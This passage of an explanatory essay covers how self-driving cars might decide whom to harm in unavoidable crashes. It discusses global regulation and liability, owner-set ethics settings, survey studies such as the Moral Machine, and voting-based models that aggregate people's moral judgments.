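The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a global framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, with support from the EU, the United Kingdom, China and the United States, among others, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. Manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as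 a competent human driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The competent-driver benchmark concerns how safely a system drives overall. It gives a developer little help in deciding what a car should do when its brakes fail, because competent drivers might react differently, for example by steering into the barrier or freezing.

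After the forum's vote, a treaty notice dated 30 July gave member countries six months to object to the regulation (United Nations, 2026). The regulation therefore could not take effect before the end of January 2027, and more than a fifth of the countries could still block it by objecting. China is also writing its own rules. Its delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that they build on a UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

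The law also determines who pays after a crash, and that depends only partly on who chose the manoeuvre. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), distinguishes the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper, which does not depend on fault, from a driver's liability, which does. A driverless car has no driver to blame, so a victim would seek compensation from the keeper and the insurer, and perhaps from the manufacturer. The ethics commission wanted ordinary product liability to apply to manufacturers, along with a duty to keep improving cars they had already delivered.

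It may be hard to prove why a car acted as it did. The EU requires the system to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends and when it detects a collision, along with the time, the place and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not list the trajectories that the planner rejected among the required data, so the family of a pedestrian who was killed could learn that the car had made an emergency manoeuvre but not how much weight the planner had given to her safety.

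### The owner's choice

In 2014 the philosopher Jason Millar proposed the tunnel problem, which raises the question of who should decide what a self-driving car does in a crash. You are riding in one on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a tunnel, a child tries to run across, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

Millar compares this to a decision about the end of one's own life. Doctors may not make such decisions for competent patients, and he doubts that engineers have the authority to make them for passengers. According to Nyholm, Millar concludes that a car should be a "proxy" for its owner's ethical outlook. The Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers of a robotics website about the case, and 44 per cent said the passenger should decide, 33 per cent said lawmakers and 12 per cent said the designer or manufacturer.

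Millar's comparison with medicine supports a passenger's right to sacrifice herself much better than it supports a right to be saved. A patient who refuses treatment gives up her own life, and a passenger who tells her car to hit the wall does something similar. If she tells it to hit the child instead, she is giving up someone else's life.

Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that the car's user could set. For example, the knob might control a number *k*, the weight of the passenger's life when a pedestrian's counts as 1. In the brake-failure case, staying on course would kill two pedestrians, a loss of 2, and swerving would kill the passenger, a loss of *k*. The car would therefore swerve if *k* were below 2 and stay on course if it were above 2. The passenger who chose *k* would share responsibility for the result.

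Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. In a hypothetical town, people ride and walk equally often, and the brake-failure case is the only danger. Each case involves one passenger and two pedestrians, so a resident's risk of being one of the pedestrians (2 units) is twice her risk of being the passenger (1 unit). Her total risk of death depends on the settings as follows.

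| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 2 |

A resident is safer by one unit if her car protects her, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses that setting, everyone has a risk of 2, whereas everyone would have a risk of 1 if every car minimised deaths. No resident can fix this by changing her own car's setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that people have self-interested reasons to want the same setting in every car, the one that gives them the best chance of surviving.

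The self-interest argument works for people who sometimes ride and sometimes walk. A resident who always rides would be safest if every car protected its passengers, and in this town the common policy benefits only those who face more risk on foot than in a car. Someone who never rides gains most from the policy but has no car setting to choose. A mandatory setting may still be right, but imposing it on someone who always rides has to be justified by fairness, because it goes against that person's self-interest.

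Patrick Lin has called personal settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose on racist or otherwise unacceptable grounds. Nyholm suggests a middle ground, with limits for everybody and some freedom within them to be more altruistic than the rules require. The EU's wording would fit this quite well. It rules out any *k* above 1, which would make people outside the car count for less than the passenger, but it doesn't rule out a *k* below 1. Leben leaves room for something similar, since a person can correct his program's estimate of what matters to her.

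The owner is also not always in the car. A robotaxi belongs to a company, and its passengers may ride for only ten minutes or disagree with each other about *k*.

### The public's moral views

The remaining option is a descriptive ethical system, trained on many people's judgments about crashes. In the brake-failure case, the car would steer into the barrier if the public cared most about how many people were harmed, and stay on course if the public cared most about traffic rules. This option leaves open whose judgments to collect and how to combine them, and the company would remain answerable for both choices.

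Learning from people's moral judgments is appealing partly because nobody has to settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi first. People who could not write a formula for weighing the number of people harmed against who is at fault may still have firm views about particular cases, and a program can look for a pattern in those views. This approach also gives pedestrians a say, which an ethics knob inside someone else's car does not.

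Leben opposes this approach, but he explains well why engineers find it attractive. In an annual image-recognition contest, the winning program's error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 to 6 per cent. The biggest improvement came when programmers turned to deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. It is natural to ask whether machines can learn moral judgment in the same way.

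### Combining them

A developer can combine these sources, because a law can forbid some weightings and leave others to be set by public judgments. Under the EU's rules, a company may not weight people by personal characteristics or put its passengers first, but it still has to decide how much fault matters. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, that is *r*, the discount on a pedestrian's risk for crossing on red, which is the same whoever the pedestrian is. The car would swerve into the barrier if people's answers implied an *r* of 0.3, and stay on course if they implied 0.6.

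The German commission allowed for a similar combination. Its rule 18 permits cars that keep learning while they drive, if they make traffic safer and do not undermine the other rules. Leben offers his theory as a framework for both learned and hand-written systems.

Some combinations conflict. Leben wants the car to estimate each person's risk partly from size and age, because both affect who survives, but age is on the German list of prohibited features. The EU's provisions also conflict with each other on age, since an 80-year-old is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old in the same collision, and age is surely a personal characteristic. A company could avoid the problem by judging vulnerability by whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or inside a vehicle, much as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

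A forbidden preference is harder to keep out of a learned system than out of a formula. If the public would rather spare children, a company could delete the age column from a table of training cases, but a car that learns from camera images can still detect who is a child. The company would have to change the pedestrian's age in a simulator, keep everything else the same, and check that the car still makes the same manoeuvre. It would also have to discard some popular answers. A company seeking EU approval could not build in a preference for passengers even if most people wanted it, though it could still use the same people's views on crossing on red.

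## What do questionnaires show about the public's crash preferences?

A company that wants the public to decide how much crossing on red should count against a pedestrian can find out what people think most cheaply by asking them. Researchers have collected tens of millions of answers about unavoidable crashes. Some preferences appear however researchers ask the question, but others disappear when respondents get one more option.

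### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

The best-known early results come from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of US residents conducted between June and November 2015. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The six surveys had 1,928 participants in total, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper. The researchers acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily resemble the American population.

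In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67 per cent expected cars to minimise casualties in practice.

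The second survey, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, and so no lives on balance, 23 per cent approved of it. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians and was strong once the car could save at least five. The brake-failure case has two pedestrians, so it falls in the range where approval was still rising.

In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding in the car themselves, in some versions with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality, with an average somewhere between 54 and 66 out of 100. But they said they would be less likely to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative (a median rating of 19) than one that would protect its passengers even if ten or 20 pedestrians died (a median of 50).

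In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs three times, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they would be to buy it. A program that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying. A program that killed one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. So these respondents had no general objection to sacrificing one person for ten, but they were more reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

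The last two surveys were about the law. In the first, 376 people gave a sacrifice a median morality rating of 70, whether a human driver or a program made it. They were more willing to legally require it of programs than of people, but even when it would save ten pedestrians, average support was only between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the final survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate the cars' crash decisions, and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties.

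Gogoll and Müller would solve this prisoner's dilemma with a compulsory setting. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that this might lead to more deaths, because if people refuse to buy the regulated cars, they will keep driving more dangerous ones.

The gap between approving and buying appeared in three separate groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain. Respondents were guessing about a future purchase when they could not yet hail a driverless taxi, and the researchers say the gap may not last. The final survey also compared a car that would sacrifice its passenger with one whose behaviour the law did not specify, so some of the drop from 59 to 21 may reflect a dislike of government rules. Robotaxi passengers, who don't buy the car, might care less about its settings or never ask what they are.

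### The Moral Machine

The 2016 surveys varied only a few details, mainly the number of pedestrians and who was in the car. To study more details at once, the same three researchers and their colleagues built a public website, the Moral Machine, and opened it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

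Each user saw two pictures of a car with failed brakes. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. The user clicked on the outcome she preferred. Each group had up to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a homeless person, a male executive, a criminal and a cat.

The researchers studied nine factors. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car has to swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one entirely random. The program also chose the three situational factors at random for every dilemma.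 Excluding the entirely random dilemmas, there were about 26 million possible scenes, so a user was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

### From clicks to an effect size

Since almost nobody judged the same scene, the researchers needed a way to isolate one factor from all the others. They used conjoint analysis, a method that political scientists apply to questions such as how much a candidate's age matters to voters. For age, the effect is

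P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

averaged over every combination of the other factors. An effect of 0 means that age made no difference on average, and an effect of 1 means that users always spared the younger group.

Suppose users judge 2,000 scenes in which a car must hit either a younger group or an older one. The car has to swerve to spare the group directly ahead of it, which is the younger group in half of the scenes and the older group in the other half.

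| Group ahead of the car | Users spare the younger group | Users spare the older group |
|---|---|---|
| Younger (1,000 scenes) | 715 | 285 |
| Older (1,000 scenes) | 775 | 225 |

Users spare the younger group in 1,490 of the 2,000 scenes, or 74.5 per cent, and the older group in 25.5 per cent. The effect of age is the difference, 0.49. In the same scenes, users keep the car on course in 285 + 775 = 1,060 cases, or 53 per cent, and make it swerve in 47 per cent, so the effect of staying on course is 0.06. This mild preference does not distort the estimate for age, because each group is ahead of the car equally often.

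These counts are invented, but the two effects are the ones Awad and colleagues found. An effect of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group about three times out of four. It does not mean that they valued a young life 49 per cent more than an old one, or that they would sacrifice two old people for one child.

The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next largest were for sparing people who crossed legally, and then people of higher status, measured by comparing executives with homeless people. The average status effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 across individual countries, which means that users spared the executives in about 60 to 75 per cent of these scenes. Preferences for fit people, women and pedestrians were weaker, and the preference for staying on course was the weakest. The researchers also compared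 single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's, and a criminal's chance was lower than a dog's.

The ranking depends partly on how the site paired the groups. In the data behind these results, scenes about age always set younger people against older ones, and scenes about sex always set men against women. If the site had also shown groups of the same age or sex, users would sometimes have had to decide on other grounds. Awad and colleagues expect that including such scenes equally often would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species and increase those of the three situational factors. The effect of age would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, which could put it below the effect of obeying the signal.

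The headline effects also don't show whom people would spare in the brake-failure case, where the choice is between two pedestrians who crossed on red and one passenger. The researchers estimated the effect of crossing legally only from scenes with pedestrians on both sides, and the effect of being a pedestrian only from scenes without signals. But the site did include scenes with a choice between passengers and people who had crossed on red, and the data are public, so an analyst could look at those scenes directly.

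### Who answered, and where

The Moral Machine's participants were not sampled but chose to take part after hearing about it. Most of those who filled in its optional survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and 27 per cent were women. As a check, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US census on sex, age, income and education, so that answers from under-represented groups counted for more. All the effects kept their direction and order except the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. That preference matters more to car companies than most of the others because the passengers are their customers.

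Reweighting can correct for having too few women in the sample, but not for differences between women who enjoy crash dilemmas and women who don't. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also note that their users may resemble the early customers for self-driving cars. That would make the data more useful to manufacturers, but it would not make the sample represent others at risk in a crash, such as elderly pedestrians.

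The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on the nine effects. A clustering program then grouped countries with similar profiles into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

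The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The three clusters differed least in their weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and their moderate preference for people who cross legally, although users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed on red.

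The clusters can exaggerate disagreement between countries, because the program compared them on standardised scores, which measure how far each country lies from the average. People in a country with an unusually low score for sparing the young may still choose to spare them most of the time. In most of the countries the researchers plotted, the effect of age lay between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. A manufacturer that used one setting everywhere would more often misjudge how strongly local people hold a preference than which outcome they prefer.

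### When respondents can ask for equal treatment

Moral Machine users who thought that a car should ignore sex had no way to say so and still had to choose whether men or women would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this design had created some of the preferences it was meant to measure.

Researchers asked 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, a series of policy questions about self-driving cars. About half had to choose which group the car should kill and which it should save, and their answers closely resembled those from the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those with the third option chose equal treatment. About 80 per cent chose equal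 treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every issue except the number of lives.

In their reply, printed with the critique, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third did not mention killing. An equally accurate wording of the third option, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", sounds much worse.

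Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, but the two samples differed, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

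The reply also included new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after their 13 dilemmas. There was one slider for each of the nine factors, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 people who adjusted at least one slider, the preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The most common setting for sex and fitness was the midpoint. The only clear reversal was for status, where users had favoured executives in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. The researchers suggest that the dilemmas had exposed a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

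The slider results are weaker evidence than they look, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on her earlier clicks. Someone who had spared children saw a slider already set towards children, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The researchers looked separately at users who had moved each slider and found much the same pattern, but those users had also seen the starting point.

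The results of the three methods compare as follows.

| Preference | Forced choice | Slider with a midpoint | Policy question with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Strong | The most common answer |
| Young over old | Strong | Strong | About 80% chose equality |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate | Strong | Equality led at first; 53% favoured the law-abiding after rewording |
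| High over low status | Moderate | Equality | 85% ignored status after rewording |
| Fit over unfit | Weak | Equality | 89% ignored fitness after rewording |
| Women over men | Weak | Equality | 93% ignored sex after rewording |

Of these six preferences, only the one for saving more lives appears with every method, though Bigman and Gray did not ask about pets. The preferences for executives, athletes and women seem to result from the forced choice, and a company that built them into a car would be following preferences that most people reject.

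Age is harder to judge. The two results may be compatible, since a person can believe that a car should ignore age and still choose to save the child when the website gives her no other basis for choosing. The sliders count against that explanation, because they did let people ignore age. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status. This doesn't resolve the matter, because they had to accept or reject the personal features together, so someone who wanted to protect children had to accept a car that also favoured the rich.

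In the brake-failure case, the uncertainty is about fault, and there are no personal features to ignore. The 53 per cent majority shows that people are divided over whether obeying the law should matter at all. It does not show how much obeying the law should matter, and a planner requires that weight to discount a pedestrian's risk.

### General opinions and particular crashes

People may also give a different kind of answer to a question about policy than to a question about one crash. In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) tested this at Hiroshima University by asking in two ways whether people distrust machines that make moral choices. The 529 participants were mostly students in seven countries.

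The indirect method tested whether people distrust machines without asking them about machines in general. Participants saw 15 crashes in which the driver had already hit one group to spare another, and rated each decision from one to five stars. Some read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI system. If people distrusted machines, they should have given the AI driver fewer stars for the same decisions, but it received about 0.1 stars more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

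For the direct method, participants rated their agreement that it was acceptable to let experienced drivers, or autonomous cars, make ethical decisions. Ratings were about 0.8 stars lower for the cars. With the plain statement, the gap was about one star, and it was about the same when participants were asked for society's opinion. It was about half a star smaller when they were first told to give their personal opinion regardless of what society might think. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people who answer a general question about ethics largely report what they think society believes.

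That may be too strong, because someone could consistently approve of a decision a car has already made without approving of cars having the power to decide. The half-star effect is better evidence, because only the instruction changed. It also bears on the other surveys. Bigman and Gray's respondents were answering general policy questions about sex and status, on which most people know the respectable answer, and the 2016 respondents were also answering a general policy question when they opposed a compulsory sacrifice. Some of these respondents may have been reporting what they expected others to accept.

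Knowing the law can also change a person's moral judgment. For *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), Bert Huang gave 952 American adults a story about a driverless car. A tree falls into the road, and the car's AI swerves to avoid it, which puts the car on course to hit two cyclists. The AI could carry on and seriously injure both of them, but it swerves again into a ditch and seriously injures the car's only passenger.

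One group of participants read that the law required the car to put its passengers first. A second read that the law required it to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, and a third read that no law covered the matter. All three groups then judged the same decision.

| What the law said | Sacrifice prohibited | Permissible | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
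| Minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

A single sentence about the law raised the share who thought the sacrifice morally required from 31 to 45 per cent, even though the question was about morality, not legality. Huang points out that if legislators consult public opinion and then pass a law, the law may shift opinion further in its own favour, and a later survey will seem to prove them right. A company that surveyed Europeans today could not be sure whether it was measuring their independent views or the influence of the EU's rule against putting passengers first.

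The share of participants who thought it morally acceptable to sacrifice one passenger for two cyclists hardly changed with the law, and was always at least 83 per cent. Huang's case has the same numbers of people as the brake-failure case, but the cyclists have done nothing wrong and nobody dies. Allowing for those differences, the result suggests that most people would tolerate a car that hit the barrier, but fewer than half would insist that it do so.

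### The respondent's seat and the missing odds

Mayer, Bell and Buchner, in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Across four experiments, people's preferred action depended strongly on their assigned role. Not every later survey has found this effect, and it may depend on how vividly people can picture themselves in the scene. Martin argues in a thesis that the 2016 dilemma gives respondents only partial access to the perspectives of the people involved.

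A company has to choose a viewpoint when it writes a survey question about crashes. The Moral Machine showed the scene from outside, where the respondent has nothing to lose. That may be the fairest viewpoint, since it resembles Rawls's thought experiment about people who do not know which position they will occupy. But customers and pedestrians will judge the car with their own safety at stake.

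All of these surveys, including the Moral Machine and the 2016 scenarios, also presented the outcomes as certain. A car's planner works with probabilities, such as a 63 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. If people cared only about expected harm, the planner could apply their answers about certain deaths to probable ones by multiplying each harm by its probability. But someone who would swerve into a barrier to save two pedestrians from certain death might want the car to stay in its lane and brake if each pedestrian had a good chance of jumping clear.

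Some researchers have moved to more ordinary traffic situations. AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions* describes a test that presents various scenarios and asks separately about the driver's character or intent, what the driver did, and what resulted. Researchers could use the answers to distinguish people who condemn a reckless manoeuvre from people who condemn only the injury it caused, which they can't do by asking people to choose between two pictures. The test's first 274 participants all had advanced degrees in philosophy, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

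### Asking the same person again

In most surveys, each person answers once and researchers treat the answer as that person's view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested that assumption by giving people the same moral choices in ten sessions over about two weeks. People chose which patient should receive a kidney, and in controversial cases they changed their answers 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that people reversed their answers 8 to 20 per cent of the time in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, which are closer to the brake-failure case.

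Instability on this scale would shrink a large majority but not overturn it. Suppose that 76 per cent of people usually favour sacrificing the passenger for ten pedestrians, and that 15 per cent of people on each side give the opposite of their usual answer when surveyed. The survey would then show 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.15, or about 68 per cent, in favour. A majority of 53 per cent, like the one for sparing people who obey the law, would shrink to about 52 per cent, and ordinary sampling error could hide it.

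The problem is worse for anyone who wants to model an individual, whether to train a program on her answers or to let her choose her own car's ethics setting. On the same assumption, a single answer differs from her usual view 15 per cent of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority would cut that to about 6 per cent if the changes are independent slips. If she has instead thought about the case and changed her mind, her latest answer is the better guide. Researchers would have to ask for her reasons to distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

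## How is a decision system trained on people's moral judgments?

Survey respondents disagree with one another, but a car with failed brakes can make only one manoeuvre. In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, an early proposal written with household robots in mind, Rzepka and Araki (2005) suggested that machines follow the majority. They reasoned that people learn to speak without studying grammar, and most behave ethically without studying ethics, so a robot might learn acceptable behaviour from records of what most people do and feel. They asked whether machines "imitating millions not few" might be safer than machines that obey rules written by a few people.

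Rzepka and Araki's program searched Japanese web pages for a phrase and counted the emotional words near it, giving "loved" and "hated" 1.3 times the weight of "liked" and "disliked". It rated beer positively, for example, but warm beer negatively. It also counted how often the phrase appeared, to measure how common the behaviour was. A later version rated simple acts, such as poisoning a dog, from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (Rzepka and Araki, 2014) reports that the approach agreed with people in 77.8 per cent of cases, and that most failures came from ignoring context.

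The program followed the majority only when more than two-thirds of the opinions agreed, and otherwise avoided acting. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop when opinion is divided, but a car with failed brakes will hit something whatever it does. People also disagree about what such a car should do, with only 53 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanting cars to favour people who obey the law. A web search also finds opinions only on subjects that people write about. Rzepka and Araki found about 41 times as much online about what to do when one cuts a finger as when one rules the world, and they thought this imbalance might keep a robot from acting on peculiar ideas. For a rare kind of crash, however, the program would have very little to learn from.

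### From pairwise choices to one set of weights

A purpose-built survey can supply the missing opinions, and a voting procedure can produce a decision even when opinion is closely divided. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, combined the two, using 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. They meant the system for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what it should do. It works in four steps:

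1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences to her choices.
3. Average the models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the averaged model to pick an outcome.

For the second step, each outcome becomes a list of 23 numbers, *x*. The list records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. Each voter has a weight for every number on the list, and β stands for her full set of weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's utility to her, written β·*x*. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds some random variation. The probability that she chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* is then

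P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*)

where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and if *x* is ahead by 1, it is 84 per cent. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

Suppose a voter's weights are −0.5 for each person killed and +0.8 if the victims were crossing on red, and all her other weights are zero. In the brake-failure case, staying on course has a utility of −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, and swerving has a utility of −0.5. The utility of swerving is 0.3 lower, so the probability that she would choose to swerve is 38 per cent. If there were a third pedestrian, the utility of staying on course would fall to −0.7 and the probability of swerving would rise to 58 per cent.

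The allowance for crossing on red is 0.8 however many pedestrians there are, because the model adds the features together. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, the discount for fault applies to each pedestrian's risk, so the total discount grows with the size of the group. A company therefore could not take the weight for fault from one model and use it in the other, even if both described the same people.

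The third step is there because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues take the mean of all the voters' weights in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

They prove that no other single set of weights in this kind of model gives utilities closer to the mean of the voters' utilities, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. At run time the car computes β̄·*x* for each available outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest value, which takes almost no time.

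### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

Picking the option with the highest average utility seems quite unlike holding an election. If a car has more than two options, different voting rules can produce different winners. Plurality counts only first choices, while the Borda count also gives points for second and lower places. A company therefore seems to need a reason to choose one rule over another.

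Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this problem with a concept they call swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if, for every ranking σ that places *a* above *b*,

π(σ) ≥ π(σ′)

where σ′ is the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped, and π is the share of voters who hold a ranking. In other words, however people rank the remaining options, putting *a* in the higher of the two places is at least as common as putting *b* there.

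Suppose the car in the brake-failure case could also steer into the oncoming lane, and 100 people rank the three options as follows.

| Barrier above staying | People | Same ranking with the two swapped | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, stay, oncoming lane | 30 | Stay, barrier, oncoming lane | 20 |
| Barrier, oncoming lane, stay | 20 | Stay, oncoming lane, barrier | 10 |
| Oncoming lane, barrier, stay | 12 | Oncoming lane, stay, barrier | 8 |

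The number on the left is larger in every row, so the barrier swap-dominates staying on course. It also swap-dominates the oncoming lane. The barrier wins under plurality, with 50 first choices against 30 and 20. It also wins the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, with 132 points against 98 and 70.

This agreement follows from the main theorem. The averaged model implies a population of imaginary voters whose rankings vary because their utilities vary randomly. In that population, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others. Any voting rule will then elect it, at least as a joint winner, if the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The result also holds if a logistic curve replaces the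 bell curve.

With the Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. For example, a car might hit the barrier when it could also swerve into the oncoming lane, but stay on course when that lane is blocked. Noothigattu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that this inconsistency cannot occur with the rankings their model generates.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the theory to two less demanding kinds of dominance. In the first, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many people prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. In the second, *a* dominates *b* if at least as many people rank *a* first as rank *b* first, at least as many rank *a* in their top two, and so on down the ranking. They again find that many voting rules select the same option, and suggest that a designer could cite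 the known merits of those rules to defend a car's decision.

Among real voters, majority preferences can form a cycle. If one person ranks the options barrier, stay, oncoming lane, a second ranks them stay, oncoming lane, barrier, and a third ranks them oncoming lane, barrier, stay, then two out of three prefer the barrier to staying, two prefer staying to the oncoming lane, and two prefer the oncoming lane to the barrier. The averaged model cannot represent such a cycle because it puts every option on a single scale. The theorems therefore show that voting rules agree about the model's imaginary voters. Whether those voters resemble the real ones depends on the fitting and the averaging.

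### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for two options, falling to 95.1 per cent for ten. This is how often, in 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The averaging step therefore loses little information, if the individual models are right. The figures don't measure how well the system predicts what people would choose.

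To test the individual models, the researchers needed voters whose true weights they knew, so they simulated 20. These voters judged outcomes with ten features, and the researchers checked how often the learned weights gave the same winner among five options as the true weights. The winners matched 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. With 30 comparisons but 20 features, they matched 74.6 per cent of the time. The real voters had answered only about 14 questions each, and their models had 23 features. The researchers acknowledge that so few answers may not be enough for accurate models of individuals.

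They also describe two remedies. One, from later work by Richard Kim and colleagues, is to assume voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that millions of other people's answers help estimate each voter's weights. The other is to ask each voter more questions. When Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied the same general method to food donations in Pittsburgh, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

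*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) is a better guide to how accurately models can predict decisions in the Moral Machine. The researchers trained several models on 80 per cent of about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, then tested the models on the rest.

| Model | Correct predictions |
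|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| All people count equally, and all animals count equally | 63.0% |
| Each character type has its own weight | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and for illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

These models predict one answer for everyone who sees a given scene, so even a perfect model could not reach 100 per cent accuracy, because people disagree. For instance, when a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat was crossing legally, 77.9 per cent of users in one version of the scene saved the woman, so the best possible prediction for that scene is right 77.9 per cent of the time.

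The fourth model, which adds up weights much as Noothigattu and colleagues' does, gave the woman only a 41 per cent chance of being saved. Its penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve outweighed her advantage over the cat, so a car that followed it would have killed her. The neural network put her chance at 80 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found that people treat a choice between a human and an animal as a special case, in which the crossing signal matters much less. Adding terms for this and five other kinds of comparison raised the simple model's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 77.1 per cent, but it affected cases in which most people would have found the earlier answer appalling. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could miss such errors.

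### Three people and one average

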